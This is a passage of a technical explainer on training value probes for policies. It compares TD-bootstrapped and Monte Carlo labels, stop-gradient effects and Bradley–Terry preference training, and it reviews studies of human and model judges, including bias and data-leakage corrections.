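The true discounted values are 0.486 and 0.405, so the true difference is 0.081. TD(0) comes closest here because the half-trained probe already predicts the values of the next states reasonably well. If the probe still predicted 0 everywhere, both TD(0) labels would be 0.

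Bootstrapping also works for a classifier. With γ = 1 and a single 0-or-1 outcome, the probability the classifier predicts one step later serves as a soft label in the cross-entropy loss.

### Where a linear probe settles

For a linear probe w·h, the passes stop changing the weights when

Σ h(sₜ) × [rₜ₊₁ + γw·h(sₜ₊₁) − w·h(sₜ)] = 0

with the sum taken over all stored transitions. Monte Carlo regression satisfies the same equation with Gₜ in place of rₜ₊₁ + γw·h(sₜ₊₁). There is one equation per weight, so the experimenter can usually solve for w directly and skip the passes. If the probe has a constant term, that term must also be 0 after the episode ends, or the probe will credit the policy with value beyond the end.

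This solution, called the TD fixed point, is generally not the linear probe closest to the true values. Let ε be the smallest root-mean-square error any linear probe could reach, with states weighted by how often the policy visits them. Monte Carlo regression reaches ε with unlimited data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the error at the TD fixed point is at most

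ε × (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

For TD(0), let V be the true values, V_fit the best linear fit to them, and V_TD the fixed point. V_fit is also the linear fit to r + γV(s′), and V_TD is the linear fit to r + γV_TD(s′). Neither averaging over next states nor fitting a linear probe can enlarge an error, so V_TD and V_fit differ by at most γ times the error of V_TD. The error of V_TD is therefore at most ε, the error of V_fit, plus γ times itself, so it is at most ε/(1 − γ).

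At γ = 0.99, the limit is 100ε for λ = 0, about 11ε for λ = 0.9 and ε for λ = 1. Because the difference between V_TD and V_fit is perpendicular to the error of V_fit, the limit for TD(0) tightens to ε/√(1 − γ²), or about 7ε. These are worst-case limits on the average error over all states. A probe with an error far below the limit can still rank candidates badly, and one near the limit can rank them well if the extra error is shared across the candidates.

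### Data from another policy

Bootstrapped targets have an advantage over recorded returns when the recordings come from a policy other than the one of interest, π. A probe f that scores state-action pairs can use the target r + γΣπ(a′ | s′)f(s′, a′), which averages over the actions π would take next. The recorded return depends on every later action the recording policy took.

But the convergence proof requires the data to contain states about as often as the policy of interest visits them. Suppose a probe has a single weight w and no constant. The first state has an activation of 1, the second has an activation of 2, and then the episode ends. Every reward is 0, so the true values are 0, while the probe predicts w and 2w. With a small step size α, training on the first state changes w by α(2γw − w), which is +0.98αw at γ = 0.99, so w moves away from 0. Training on the second state changes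 w by −4αw.

If both states appear equally often, the second change is larger and w shrinks to 0. If the second state appears less than about a quarter as often as the first, w grows without limit. This can happen because the recording policy rarely reached the second state or because the experimenter removed examples of it. Ren and colleagues discarded most low-return examples to balance their data, which didn't endanger convergence with Monte Carlo labels but might with bootstrapped ones. Solving the equations directly prevents the weights from growing without limit, but the error bound no longer applies.

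### Two answers from eight episodes

Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which Monte Carlo and TD disagree. It has two states, here called X and Y, and no discounting. One episode starts in X, earns 0, moves to Y, earns 0 and ends. Seven episodes start in Y, of which six earn 1 and one earns 0.

Both methods give V(Y) = 6/8 = 0.75. The only episode through X returned 0, so Monte Carlo gives V(X) = 0. TD gives V(X) = 0 + V(Y) = 0.75, because X led to Y with no reward. The Monte Carlo answer has the smallest squared error on the recorded returns. The TD answer is correct for the process that best fits the recorded transitions, provided that what happens after Y doesn't depend on how the episode got there.

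Suppose a selector must choose between a candidate that leads to X and one that leads to another state with a value of 0.50, estimated from many episodes. Monte Carlo labels favour the other state and TD labels favour X. If X and Y are robot positions, and Y looks and behaves the same however the robot reached it, TD labels lead to the better choice because they estimate X's value from eight episodes instead of one.

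The reverse holds if arriving from X leaves the robot with a poor grip that the hidden state doesn't show. Then nearly every episode through X will fail, and more data will confirm the Monte Carlo estimate. TD will still give X the same value as Y, however many failures it sees. (A real probe trained on Monte Carlo returns would probably score X somewhere between 0 and 0.75, since X and Y are likely to share features.)

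### When bootstrapping reduces error

In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out how much TD gains from sharing data in this way. They studied processes with a finite number of states and kept a separate value estimate for each state, so there was no approximation error.

In one example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, which is the same for every version, and some of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates a version's value as the share of its own visitors who bought. TD multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from all visitors who reached that page.

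Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 5% of visitors click, and 10% of those who click buy, so the true value is 0.005. The standard error is about 0.0022 for Monte Carlo and 0.0007 for TD, so TD's mean squared error is about a tenth of Monte Carlo's.

Cheikhi and Russo's theorem shows that, for any such process, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches a weighted average as the number of episodes grows. The average covers s and every state s′ that can follow it. The value averaged for each s′ is the share of visits to s′ that come after a visit to s, and the value for s itself is 1. States get more weight if episodes from s visit them often and if the next step from them is uncertain. In the shop, the page has a share of 1 and a weight of 9.5%, while the checkout has a share of 0.01 and a weight of 90.5%. The average is 0.10, which matches the direct calculation.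 If no other starting point leads to the same later states, every share is 1 and TD has no advantage over Monte Carlo.

The gain can be even larger for the difference between two values, which determines their ranking. If two versions have click rates of 5% and 4%, TD scores them as 0.05 and 0.04 times the estimated purchase rate. Even if that estimate is twice the true rate, the first version still ranks higher, because the error multiplies both scores by the same factor. Monte Carlo estimates the two versions from separate visitors, so their errors are independent.

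Cheikhi and Russo show that, in general, TD's error in estimating the difference between two states' values depends on the crossing time, which is roughly how long it takes before one episode reaches a state the other has already visited, because everything after that point cancels. Monte Carlo's error typically grows with the full length of the episode. They simulated 2,000 episodes of a process with five possible states at each step. At 120 steps, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's for individual values and as little as a hundredth for the difference between two values.

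Bootstrapped labels seem well suited to comparing candidate actions. Two short robot movements from the same position may soon lead to nearly the same situation, and a probe trained on these labels would then compare them mainly by what happened before that point.

It is less clear how much of the gain carries over to frozen probes. A probe trained on Monte Carlo returns already shares data between states with similar activations, so it has less to gain from TD than a table with one entry per state. The gain also disappears if the state records too much history. If the checkout state included which page the visitor had seen, no two versions would share it, and TD would give the same answer as Monte Carlo. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so two different continuations never reach the same state. They can share data only if their hidden states become similar.

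### When bootstrapping spreads error

Bootstrapping also spreads errors from one state's value estimate to another's. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with two rooms separated by a solid wall. Only one room contains a reward, so every position in the other is worth 0. The value changes abruptly at the wall, but a neural network that takes map coordinates as input tends to give similar values to nearby positions.

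With Monte Carlo labels, the network overestimated values in a narrow strip along the wall in the empty room, but with TD labels the overestimate spread across much of the room. Suppose the network gives a position beside the wall a value of 0.30 instead of 0. At γ = 0.99, repeated bootstrapping gives a value of about 0.25 to a position that always leads there in 20 steps, even though every recorded return from that earlier position was 0. The probe would then assign higher values to movements towards the wall than to other movements.

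A frozen probe may have the same problem if the policy's activations barely distinguish two situations with very different prospects, such as an object just inside a gripper's reach and one just outside it, because the probe can't change the features to separate them. Monte Carlo labels would leave most of the error near these states, while bootstrapped labels would spread it back to the decisions that lead to them.

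The better target therefore depends on the amount of data. In most of the simple mazes that Penedones and colleagues tested, TD was more accurate with few episodes and Monte Carlo was more accurate with many. In four Atari games, TD did well at every amount of data they tried. A λ-weighted target wasn't a reliable compromise, because λ = 0.75 worked well in the mazes but was the worst setting in the Atari games.

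The paper's own method chooses between the targets state by state. It trains three networks on Monte Carlo returns and uses their disagreement to build a 95% interval for each state's value. The method uses the TD target if it falls inside the interval, and the interval's midpoint otherwise. Averaged over all ten environments, this had lower error than either target alone. The paper trained whole networks, but training three extra probes on frozen features would take little compute.

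### Why the label must stay fixed

Step 3 of the procedure holds the labels fixed while the probe changes. In gradient-based training, this requires an explicit stop-gradient, which treats part of the loss as a constant. Without it, minimising [r + γf(h(s′)) − f(h(s))]² moves the earlier prediction towards the later one, as intended, but also moves the later one towards the earlier one.

In the robot example, suppose the policy picks A and B equally often and the episode ends one step later, with no discounting. Let P be the probe's score for the parent state, where the robot chooses, and let a and b be its scores for the states after A and B. With a stop-gradient, a = 0.60, b = 0.50 and P = 0.55, all of which are correct. Without it, the squared errors are smallest when

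P = (a + b)/2, a = (P + 0.60)/2, b = (P + 0.50)/2

The solution is P = 0.55, a = 0.575 and b = 0.525. The gap between A and B is half its true size, though A still ranks first.

The gap shrinks because the average of (P − next score)² equals (P − average next score)² plus the variance of the next scores. That variance comes from the difference between the candidates, so the loss penalises the probe for scoring them differently, and more data doesn't fix this.

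Longer episodes make the problem worse. If each candidate leads through a fixed chain of m states before the outcome, the gap at the first state shrinks to 1/(m + 1) of its true size. With nine states in each chain, A and B differ by only 0.01, which a penalty on large weights could easily erase.

With more than two candidates, even the order at a single decision can change. Suppose the policy picks equally among three candidates with success rates of 70%, 60% and 20%. The first leads through nine states before the outcome, and the others each lead through one. Their scores are 0.45, 0.51 and 0.31, so the 60% candidate ranks above the 70% candidate. The 60% candidate's score moves halfway from the parent's score to its true value, while the 70% candidate's score moves only a tenth of the way.

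Without a stop-gradient, each state's score moves towards its parent's score, which can also make comparisons between states with different parents wrong. Suppose one starting state leads equally often to states worth 0.90 and 0.50, and another leads equally often to states worth 0.55 and 0.15. All four of these later states are one step from the end. Training without a stop-gradient gives scores of 0.80 and 0.60 for the first pair and 0.45 and 0.25 for the second, so the state worth 0.50 ranks above the one worth 0.55. A tree search that compares branches with different parents would expand the worse of these two states.

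### A value probe trained on TD error

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct example of bootstrapped training on frozen activations. Their probe is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that reads a language model's hidden state at one layer. They sampled one response per problem, gave each response a reward of 1 or 0, and trained the probe to minimise squared TD error over all tokens, with γ = 0.99999. The paper doesn't mention a stop-gradient.

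The probe was tested at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two benchmarks, MATH500 (competition maths) and ARC (science questions).

| Predictor of a correct answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Value probe trained on TD error | 0.67 |
| Question length | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.52 |
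| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

The difference between 0.67 and 0.60 does not isolate the effect of the target, because the value probe is nonlinear and the baseline is linear. Xu and colleagues also removed varying shares of the value probe's inputs and reported its AUROC at the best setting, an advantage the baseline didn't have. Training the same network on final outcomes would isolate the target's effect, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. For the smallest model, question length alone beat the value probe on both benchmarks, with 0.77 against 0.71 on the maths problems.

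Xu and colleagues argue that a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed properties of the question, whereas TD enforces consistency from step to step. But these AUROCs are measured at the end of the question, when the probe has information only about the question, so they provide no evidence about ranking responses.

The two targets may also produce similar probes in this setup because, with one response per problem, no two training episodes share a state after the question. A probe flexible enough to memorise the training data could reach almost zero TD error by predicting each response's outcome at every token, which is also what outcome labels would teach it. Any benefit from bootstrapping has to come from similar activations in different responses.

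The study's other main finding is that the probe's AUROC barely changed when Xu and colleagues removed 99% of the hidden state's dimensions from its input. Setting the most important 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its maths accuracy from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. With a random 1% set to zero, accuracy was 74.6%. They call this preliminary evidence, since the selected dimensions might vary between training runs or simply have large activations. The result suggests that the model uses those dimensions, but it doesn't favour one training target over another.

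### A probe trained on changes in value

Xu and colleagues' second probe did rank candidates. They split each response into paragraphs, sampled several continuations from every paragraph boundary, and used the success rates to estimate the value there. They labeled each paragraph with the change in value across it, δₜ = γV̂(sₜ) − V̂(sₜ₋₁), and trained a small network to predict this change from the paragraph's average activations.

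The label has the form of a TD error, but it is a Monte Carlo target because V̂ comes from finished rollouts rather than the probe. Subtracting the previous value could help with ranking because it removes much of the difference between easy and hard problems without changing the order of candidates at a given decision.

The label is noisier because it contains the errors of two estimates. Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3 in either direction. With eight rollouts at each boundary (an illustrative number), a paragraph that leaves the true chance of success at 0.50 would pass this filter 21% of the time. Even on the paragraphs they kept, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model.

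In the search test, the model wrote four candidates at each paragraph boundary and continued from the one with the highest predicted change. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative, which used the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct. The gains over random choice for the three models were 2.3, 7.9 and 8.3 points. Choosing with a probe trained on MATH500 also raised accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems, from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%.

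This is better evidence for ranking than the AUROC result, because it comes from using the probe to choose between continuations of the same text. But Xu and colleagues used the best layer for each model and didn't compare the target with plain success rates or final outcomes.

### Comparisons with direct training

In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared TD training with two baselines that used more direct labels, one for final outcomes and the other for individual steps. They finetuned whole language models as reward models, so their results reflect changes to the features as well as the target. On MATH-500, each model picked one solution per problem from 128 or 1,024 samples.

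| Reward model | Qwen-7B, best of 128 | Qwen-7B, best of 1,024 | Llama-8B, best of 128 | Llama-8B, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 52.0% | 54.8% | 42.2% | 42.8% |
| Step-trained | 53.4% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| TD-trained | 54.2% | 58.4% | 43.2% | 45.6% |

The TD-trained model beat the outcome-trained model in all four columns but lost to the step-trained model in the third column. Its lead over the step-trained model is at most 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 problems. The 58.4% score matches that of the version that looks one step ahead. Versions that look two and three steps ahead scored 56.2% and 56.8%, about the same as the step-trained model.

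The TD labels also contain information that outcome labels lack, because each step's reward depends on its length and on whether it is correct. The method limits the target to between 0 and 1. By the published formulas, the reward for a correct step is between 1 and 2, so adding a prediction between 0 and 1 and applying the limit always gives a one-step target of exactly 1. The reward for an incorrect step is between −10 and 0, and the target is exactly 0 over about four-fifths of the length range. Unless the code differs from the formulas, the one-step labels therefore mostly record whether the step is correct, and the model's own predictions seldom affect them, so the comparison is weak evidence for bootstrapping.

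Zhang, Cai and colleagues also report smoother predictions, with an average TD error of 0.174 compared with 0.281 for the step-trained model. Smoother predictions aren't necessarily more accurate, since a model that gives every intermediate step the same score has no TD error until the end but can't rank them.

### Copying labels from an existing critic

If a policy comes with a critic, an experimenter can label each hidden state with the critic's prediction and train a probe to reproduce it. These labels need no new rollouts and don't depend on the luck of a single episode. But the probe also learns the critic's errors, and a close match shows only that the probe imitates the critic.

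Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, used this method on agents that play Pong. They trained probes on layers of the policy and value networks, using the value network's outputs as labels. Those outputs were nearly constant until the ball had passed the agent, when the point was already lost. A probe that matched them perfectly would therefore give almost no help in choosing a movement while the agent could still reach the ball. The study was exploratory and didn't measure the probes against the value network or actual returns.

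A comment under the post lists other losses for such a probe. The first two are squared TD error and squared error against returns, and the comment suggests that returns may be more stable because their labels don't depend on the probe. A third term rewards variance in the predictions. This addresses a weakness of TD error, since a constant prediction has almost no error when rewards are rare, but it also rewards variance unrelated to success. The last term requires the agent's policy to have a higher value than noisy versions of itself.

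Critics for language models can be just as uninformative about individual steps. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) estimated values at several points in each response by sampling continuations, then checked how often the critic's predictions moved in the same direction as these estimates from one point to the next. The directions matched 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. Errors in the sampled values lower these figures somewhat, but a probe that copied such a critic would have little basis for choosing between next steps.

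This doesn't count against bootstrapping, because the critics learned from the final outcome repeated at every token. Wang, Li and colleagues kept that label and changed the form of the prediction. Their critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum to a probability. The true value has the same structure: when the policy takes action a, the log-odds of success change by

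ln[P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

In the robot example, A makes up 54.5% of the actions in successful episodes and 44.4% in failed ones. The log of their ratio is 0.205, which raises the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.60.

With a fixed policy and the same cross-entropy loss, agreement on direction was 50.7% for a standard critic and 52.7% for the cumulative one. The gain is small, and the critics were full networks. A probe on frozen activations could use the same cumulative form, with either outcome or bootstrapped labels.

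## Training on preference comparisons

A value probe can learn to rank candidates from preference comparisons, even though a comparison doesn't show how much better one candidate is. People can also often say which of two half-finished attempts looks better even when they couldn't score either one.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose the probe gives candidates A and B the scores f(A) and f(B). The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A wins a comparison with probability

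P(A beats B) = σ(f(A) − f(B))

where σ is the function used in logistic regression. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of

−ln σ(f(winner) − f(loser))

over the recorded pairs. Pairs that the probe already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on the weights, while pairs that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin have the most.

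For a linear probe, f = w·h + b, the constant b cancels and the lead is w·(h_A − h_B). Training is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two hidden states, with no constant term. The subtraction removes anything the two states share, such as a component that encodes task difficulty. The web-shop probe of Luo and colleagues had this form, with labels from measured success rates.

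Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the model assumes each judge sees each candidate's true score plus a personal error and picks the candidate with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, the normal cumulative distribution function Φ replaces the logistic function σ. Both functions increase with the difference in true scores, so the choice between them should seldom affect a ranking. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model.

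### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same number to f(A) and f(B) leaves the loss unchanged. If the two options in each pair always come from the same decision, each decision has its own free constant, which no amount of data can determine. For example, scores of 0.4 and 0 fit the comparisons exactly as well as 10.4 and 10.

A probe uses the same weights at every decision, which limits its freedom to shift all candidates' scores by the same amount but doesn't remove it. Suppose one feature of the hidden state shows whether the robot has already dropped the object, and has the same value for all candidates at a decision. The comparisons provide no information about this feature's weight, and a penalty on large weights sets it to 0. The probe can still choose correctly between candidates, but its score won't fall when the robot has dropped the object. This matters only when a selector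 compares scores from different decisions.

In return, the probe no longer has to fit differences between decisions, which made up 94% of the variance in the earlier example. All of the loss now depends on the order of candidates.

Comparisons determine the size of the gap between two candidates' scores only if the better candidate sometimes loses. If A beats B 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If a judge always prefers A, the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so without a penalty no gap fits best. Such a judge gives the same labels whether A's true value is 0.01 or 0.50 higher than B's.

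### From outcomes to comparisons

An experimenter can build comparisons from rollouts, without a judge. They run one rollout after A and one after B, and count a candidate as the winner if its rollout succeeds and the other fails. In the robot example, A wins 30% of pairs, B wins 20%, and the other half are ties, as calculated earlier. After discarding the ties, A wins 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60% of the remaining pairs.

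With success rates p_A and p_B, the odds that A wins an untied pair are

p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_B(1 − p_A)] = [p_A/(1 − p_A)] / [p_B/(1 − p_B)]

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the log-odds of success after A minus the log-odds after B. Here that is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.405, and σ(0.405) = 0.60, which matches the direct count. A probe trained on these pairs therefore learns the log-odds of success, plus an unknown constant for each decision. Logistic regression on outcome labels estimates the same log-odds without the constant. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, the two methods rank candidates identically.

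Half the pairs are ties and yield no label, and the share rises to 94% when success rates are 98% and 96%. Ties don't help order A and B, because a pair with two successes or two failures adds the same amount to both averages. The 133 rollouts per candidate needed for 95% reliability contain about 66 untied pairs, which carry all the information about the order. Discarding ties does lose information about the decision as a whole, since two successes suggest that the decision is easy.

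The experimenter can instead keep the ties and label them 0.5. A's average label is then 0.5 + (p_A − p_B)/2, or 0.55, which reflects the difference in success rates rather than the difference in log-odds. This can change which feature gets the larger weight. In an earlier example, a firm grip raised the success rate from 1% to 5% on a hard task, and a clear path raised it from 50% to 60% on a moderate one. Without ties, a pairwise probe learns weights of 1.65 for the grip and 0.41 for the path, the same as logistic regression on outcomes. With ties labeled 0.5, it learns 0.08 and 0.20, so the path ranks higher.

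Comparing single discounted returns is riskier, because a comparison ignores the size of the difference. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time in 101 steps and B succeeds 50% of the time in 100 steps. At γ = 0.999, A's expected return is 0.54 and B's is 0.45. But B has the higher return whenever it succeeds, which is 50% of the time, while A has the higher return only when it succeeds and B fails, which is 30% of the time. B therefore wins 62.5% of untied pairs, and more data won't correct the order. Comparing outcomes avoids this problem, as does comparing averages over many rollouts.

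### Which candidates to compare

Ordinary recordings contain only one action per decision, so pairs built from them compare candidates from different decisions. In the earlier variance example, most of the difference between two such candidates comes from the decisions themselves. A probe trained on these pairs would therefore mostly learn which situations are easy.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue for comparing responses to different prompts. They generated two responses per prompt with six language models and trained small reward models on fixed embeddings (vectors that represent a prompt and response together). They used an existing reward model to simulate a judge that chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two true scores and β controls the judge's accuracy. When tested on picking one of 500 responses to a new prompt, models trained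 on pairs from different prompts picked better responses than models trained on pairs from the same prompt.

The judge makes fewer mistakes when the gap between two scores is wider, and responses to different prompts tend to have wider gaps than responses to the same prompt. For example, if scores for one prompt are normally distributed, the judge labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly when β times the scores' standard deviation is 1, and 84.3% when it is about 3.2.

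In a follow-up, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt. Same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful model when it compared the two middle-ranked responses. Cross-prompt pairs had a much smaller advantage when the comparison was between the best and worst responses. Wide gaps in quality therefore seem to matter more than different prompts, though finding the best and worst responses in advance requires a reward model or many rollouts.

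The simulated judge could compare answers to unrelated questions as reliably as answers to the same question, but a person might find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof. Pairs can also be too unequal to be informative. For a probe with one weight, the information in a comparison is proportional to Δ²P(1 − P), where Δ is the lead and P is the chance that the better candidate wins. This is highest when P is about 92%. Beyond that, the result is so predictable that each comparison adds little information.

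### What a human comparison expresses

When people compare parts of an episode, it isn't obvious what makes them prefer one part. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested two possibilities. People might prefer the segment in which more reward arrives, which the paper calls its partial return:

P(1 beats 2) = σ(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

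Or they might prefer the segment whose actions fall less far short of the best available ones. The shortfall is the segment's regret:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(1 beats 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

V* and Q* measure value when the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards. Suppose every step in a grid gives a reward of −1. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

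To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The players learned what each event was worth in dollars, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing players who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the vehicle's position more. The game had no randomness and the players knew its rewards, so people may judge less familiar tasks differently.

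*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a third reading, the change in expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in the segment plus the value of its last state, minus the value of its first state. This change equals negative regret when nothing is random. According to the paper, both this reading and regret fit human preferences better than partial return does.

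The three readings can rank the same two robot segments differently. Suppose A and B are the only two actions, worth 0.60 and 0.50 as before, and the best policy takes over after either one. The judge watches one short segment after each. A's segment ends in a state worth 0.20 through bad luck, while B's ends in a state worth 0.80 through good luck. Neither task is finished, so there has been no reward yet.

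| Reading | Segment after A | Segment after B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Change in expected return | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20 | B |
| Negative regret | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | A |

If people judge segments by partial return and reward comes only at the end of an episode, comparisons of segments that stop before the end give the probe nothing to learn from. If they judge by change in expected return, luck affects their choices, and the probe needs many pairs to average it out. If they judge by regret, they are more likely to prefer the segment with the better decisions, however it turned out.

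*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model trained on regret-based preferences learns a score that approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). The simplest correct way to use this score is to take the action with the highest one, which a value probe that ranks candidates already does. But Q* assumes the best possible continuation, not the frozen policy's. A judge may prefer an action that an expert could turn into a success even if the policy would fail after it.

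The score can mislead a search that treats it as a reward and adds it up along a path. Exact advantages would be safe to add up, because the best action in every state scores 0. But if people compare segments of equal length and the model assumes partial return, a constant added to every step cancels out of the comparison, so training does not correct it. If a probe's scores were all 0.1 too high, the search would favour longer paths. In the grid where each step has a reward of -1, adding 2 to every reward makes avoiding the goal the best policy.

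Judging by regret also changes what the probe learns from comparisons between different decisions. Regret measures an action relative to V*(s), so a good action in a bad position beats a poor action in an easy one. Pairs judged by regret would therefore train the probe to rank candidates within decisions, while pairs judged by the chance of success would mostly train it to recognise easy situations. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and the interface, so it makes sense to tell judges which to consider.

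Regret and partial return give the same preference probabilities for two finished responses to the same prompt if the conversation ends there. The probabilities can differ if the conversation continues, because one response may leave the user better prepared for the next question.

### Inconsistent and biased judges

In the delivery game, people could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues labelled "same" as 0.5 for each segment and dropped the "can't tell" answers. Forcing a choice between equal candidates has the same average effect as labelling them 0.5 if the judge chooses at random.

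Random mistakes by a judge shrink the better candidate's lead but don't reverse it, as with random grading errors. Sun and colleagues assume, more realistically, that mistakes become more common as the candidates get closer but that the judge is never worse than chance. The order is still preserved, though close pairs need many comparisons.

Many judges also favour responses shown in a particular position, first or second. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, had the language model Gemini 3 Pro compare 1,000 pairs of responses in both orders. The verdict depended on the order for 22.8% of the pairs. Showing each pair in both orders turns most of this bias into ties, while showing it in a random order turns most of it into random error.

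Errors linked to a candidate's style are more harmful, as with outcome graders. Suppose A's true lead over B is 0.405, but B's answers are usually longer and the judge's bias toward length adds 0.5 to B's score. The lead becomes −0.095, and A wins only 48% of comparisons. Any probe that can detect length will learn the same bias. The experimenter can add the difference in length as an extra input during training and leave it out when scoring candidates. This works only if the probe can separate the effects of length and quality, which is hard when better answers also tend to be longer.

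Judges can also disagree in a way that no set of scores can represent. Suppose three judges rank the same candidates A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

### Pairwise and single-reply training on frozen states

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) compared pairwise training with an ordinary classifier on the same frozen activations. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, another version of the looped model Kirin tested on logic puzzles. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, trained on 32,000 pairs and tested on 8,000.

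The pairwise probe was a logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' states. The single-reply probe was trained to predict 1 for each preferred reply and 0 for each rejected one, and at test time its pick was the reply with the higher score. The pairwise probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs and the single-reply probe in 60.8%, a difference of 0.7 points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7). With the states from all four passes through the layers as input, both probes did slightly worse, and the pairwise probe led by 1.3 points (0.3 to 2.3).

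The similarity is not surprising, because both probes rank replies by w·h and differ only in training. The single-reply labels also contained exactly one 1 and one 0 per conversation, so the probe couldn't predict them from the conversation's difficulty or topic. With plain outcome labels, a classifier can lower its loss by learning which prompts are easy. Kirin's comparison therefore doesn't show whether pairwise training would beat outcome labels that vary between prompts. The regularisation was also twice as strong for the pairwise probe, and the shared conversation didn't cancel exactly between the two replies because their different lengths gave it different weight in each average.

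Rules based on the length of the replies and the size of their hidden-state vectors picked the preferred reply in only 52% to 53% of pairs, so the probes learned more than length and vector size. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, and one that read both replies together reached 65.6%. This difference was too uncertain to settle whether reading the replies together helps. Nikulkov trained a whole 8-billion-parameter reward model on the same collection, and it picked the preferred reply in 72.2% of test pairs.

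An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported far higher figures and claimed that the model encodes preference as a comparison between replies. The new version corrects the figures and withdraws the evidence for that claim.

| Model tested | First version | Corrected | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator network | 95.2% | 64.7% | Preferred reply always came first in the test |
| Pairwise linear probe | 84.5% | 61.5% | Test data contained mirror images of training pairs |
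| Single-reply linear probe, one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% | Most test replies had their partner in the training data |

The evaluator had learned to prefer the first reply. In a rerun of the original test, it scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. The pairwise probe's dataset contained each difference vector and its negative, and a random split put many of these pairs across the training and test sets. A linear probe without a constant gives opposite scores to opposite vectors, so a probe that fits a training vector also classifies its negative correctly. The single-reply probe scored below chance because it associated a test reply with its training partner, which came from the same conversation but had the opposite label.

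The second version fixed the split but cut off the end of long conversations, where the replies are. This made the two inputs identical in 7.7% of test pairs, all of which counted as errors, and lowered the pairwise probe's accuracy by four to five points. Anyone training a probe on pairs can check for all three problems by scoring both orders, keeping each pair on one side of the split, and counting identical inputs.

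Sun and colleagues compared pairwise and single-item training more broadly, in more than 12,000 runs on fixed embeddings. They wanted order consistency, meaning that the learned scores rank any two responses as the true scores do. A single-item classifier can achieve this because a response's chance of beating a random opponent rises with its true score. If opponents come from the same prompt, the order holds within that prompt but not necessarily between prompts.

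In tests with simulated judges, whose error rates ranged from 5% to 38%, the classifiers generally chose better responses from 500 samples than the Bradley–Terry models did, and they lost less accuracy as label errors increased. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues also prove that agreement with the labels implies agreement with the true order, but only if the model agrees with nearly every label and the judges are rarely wrong. Noisy human preferences like those in HH-RLHF meet neither condition.

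### Scoring unfinished responses

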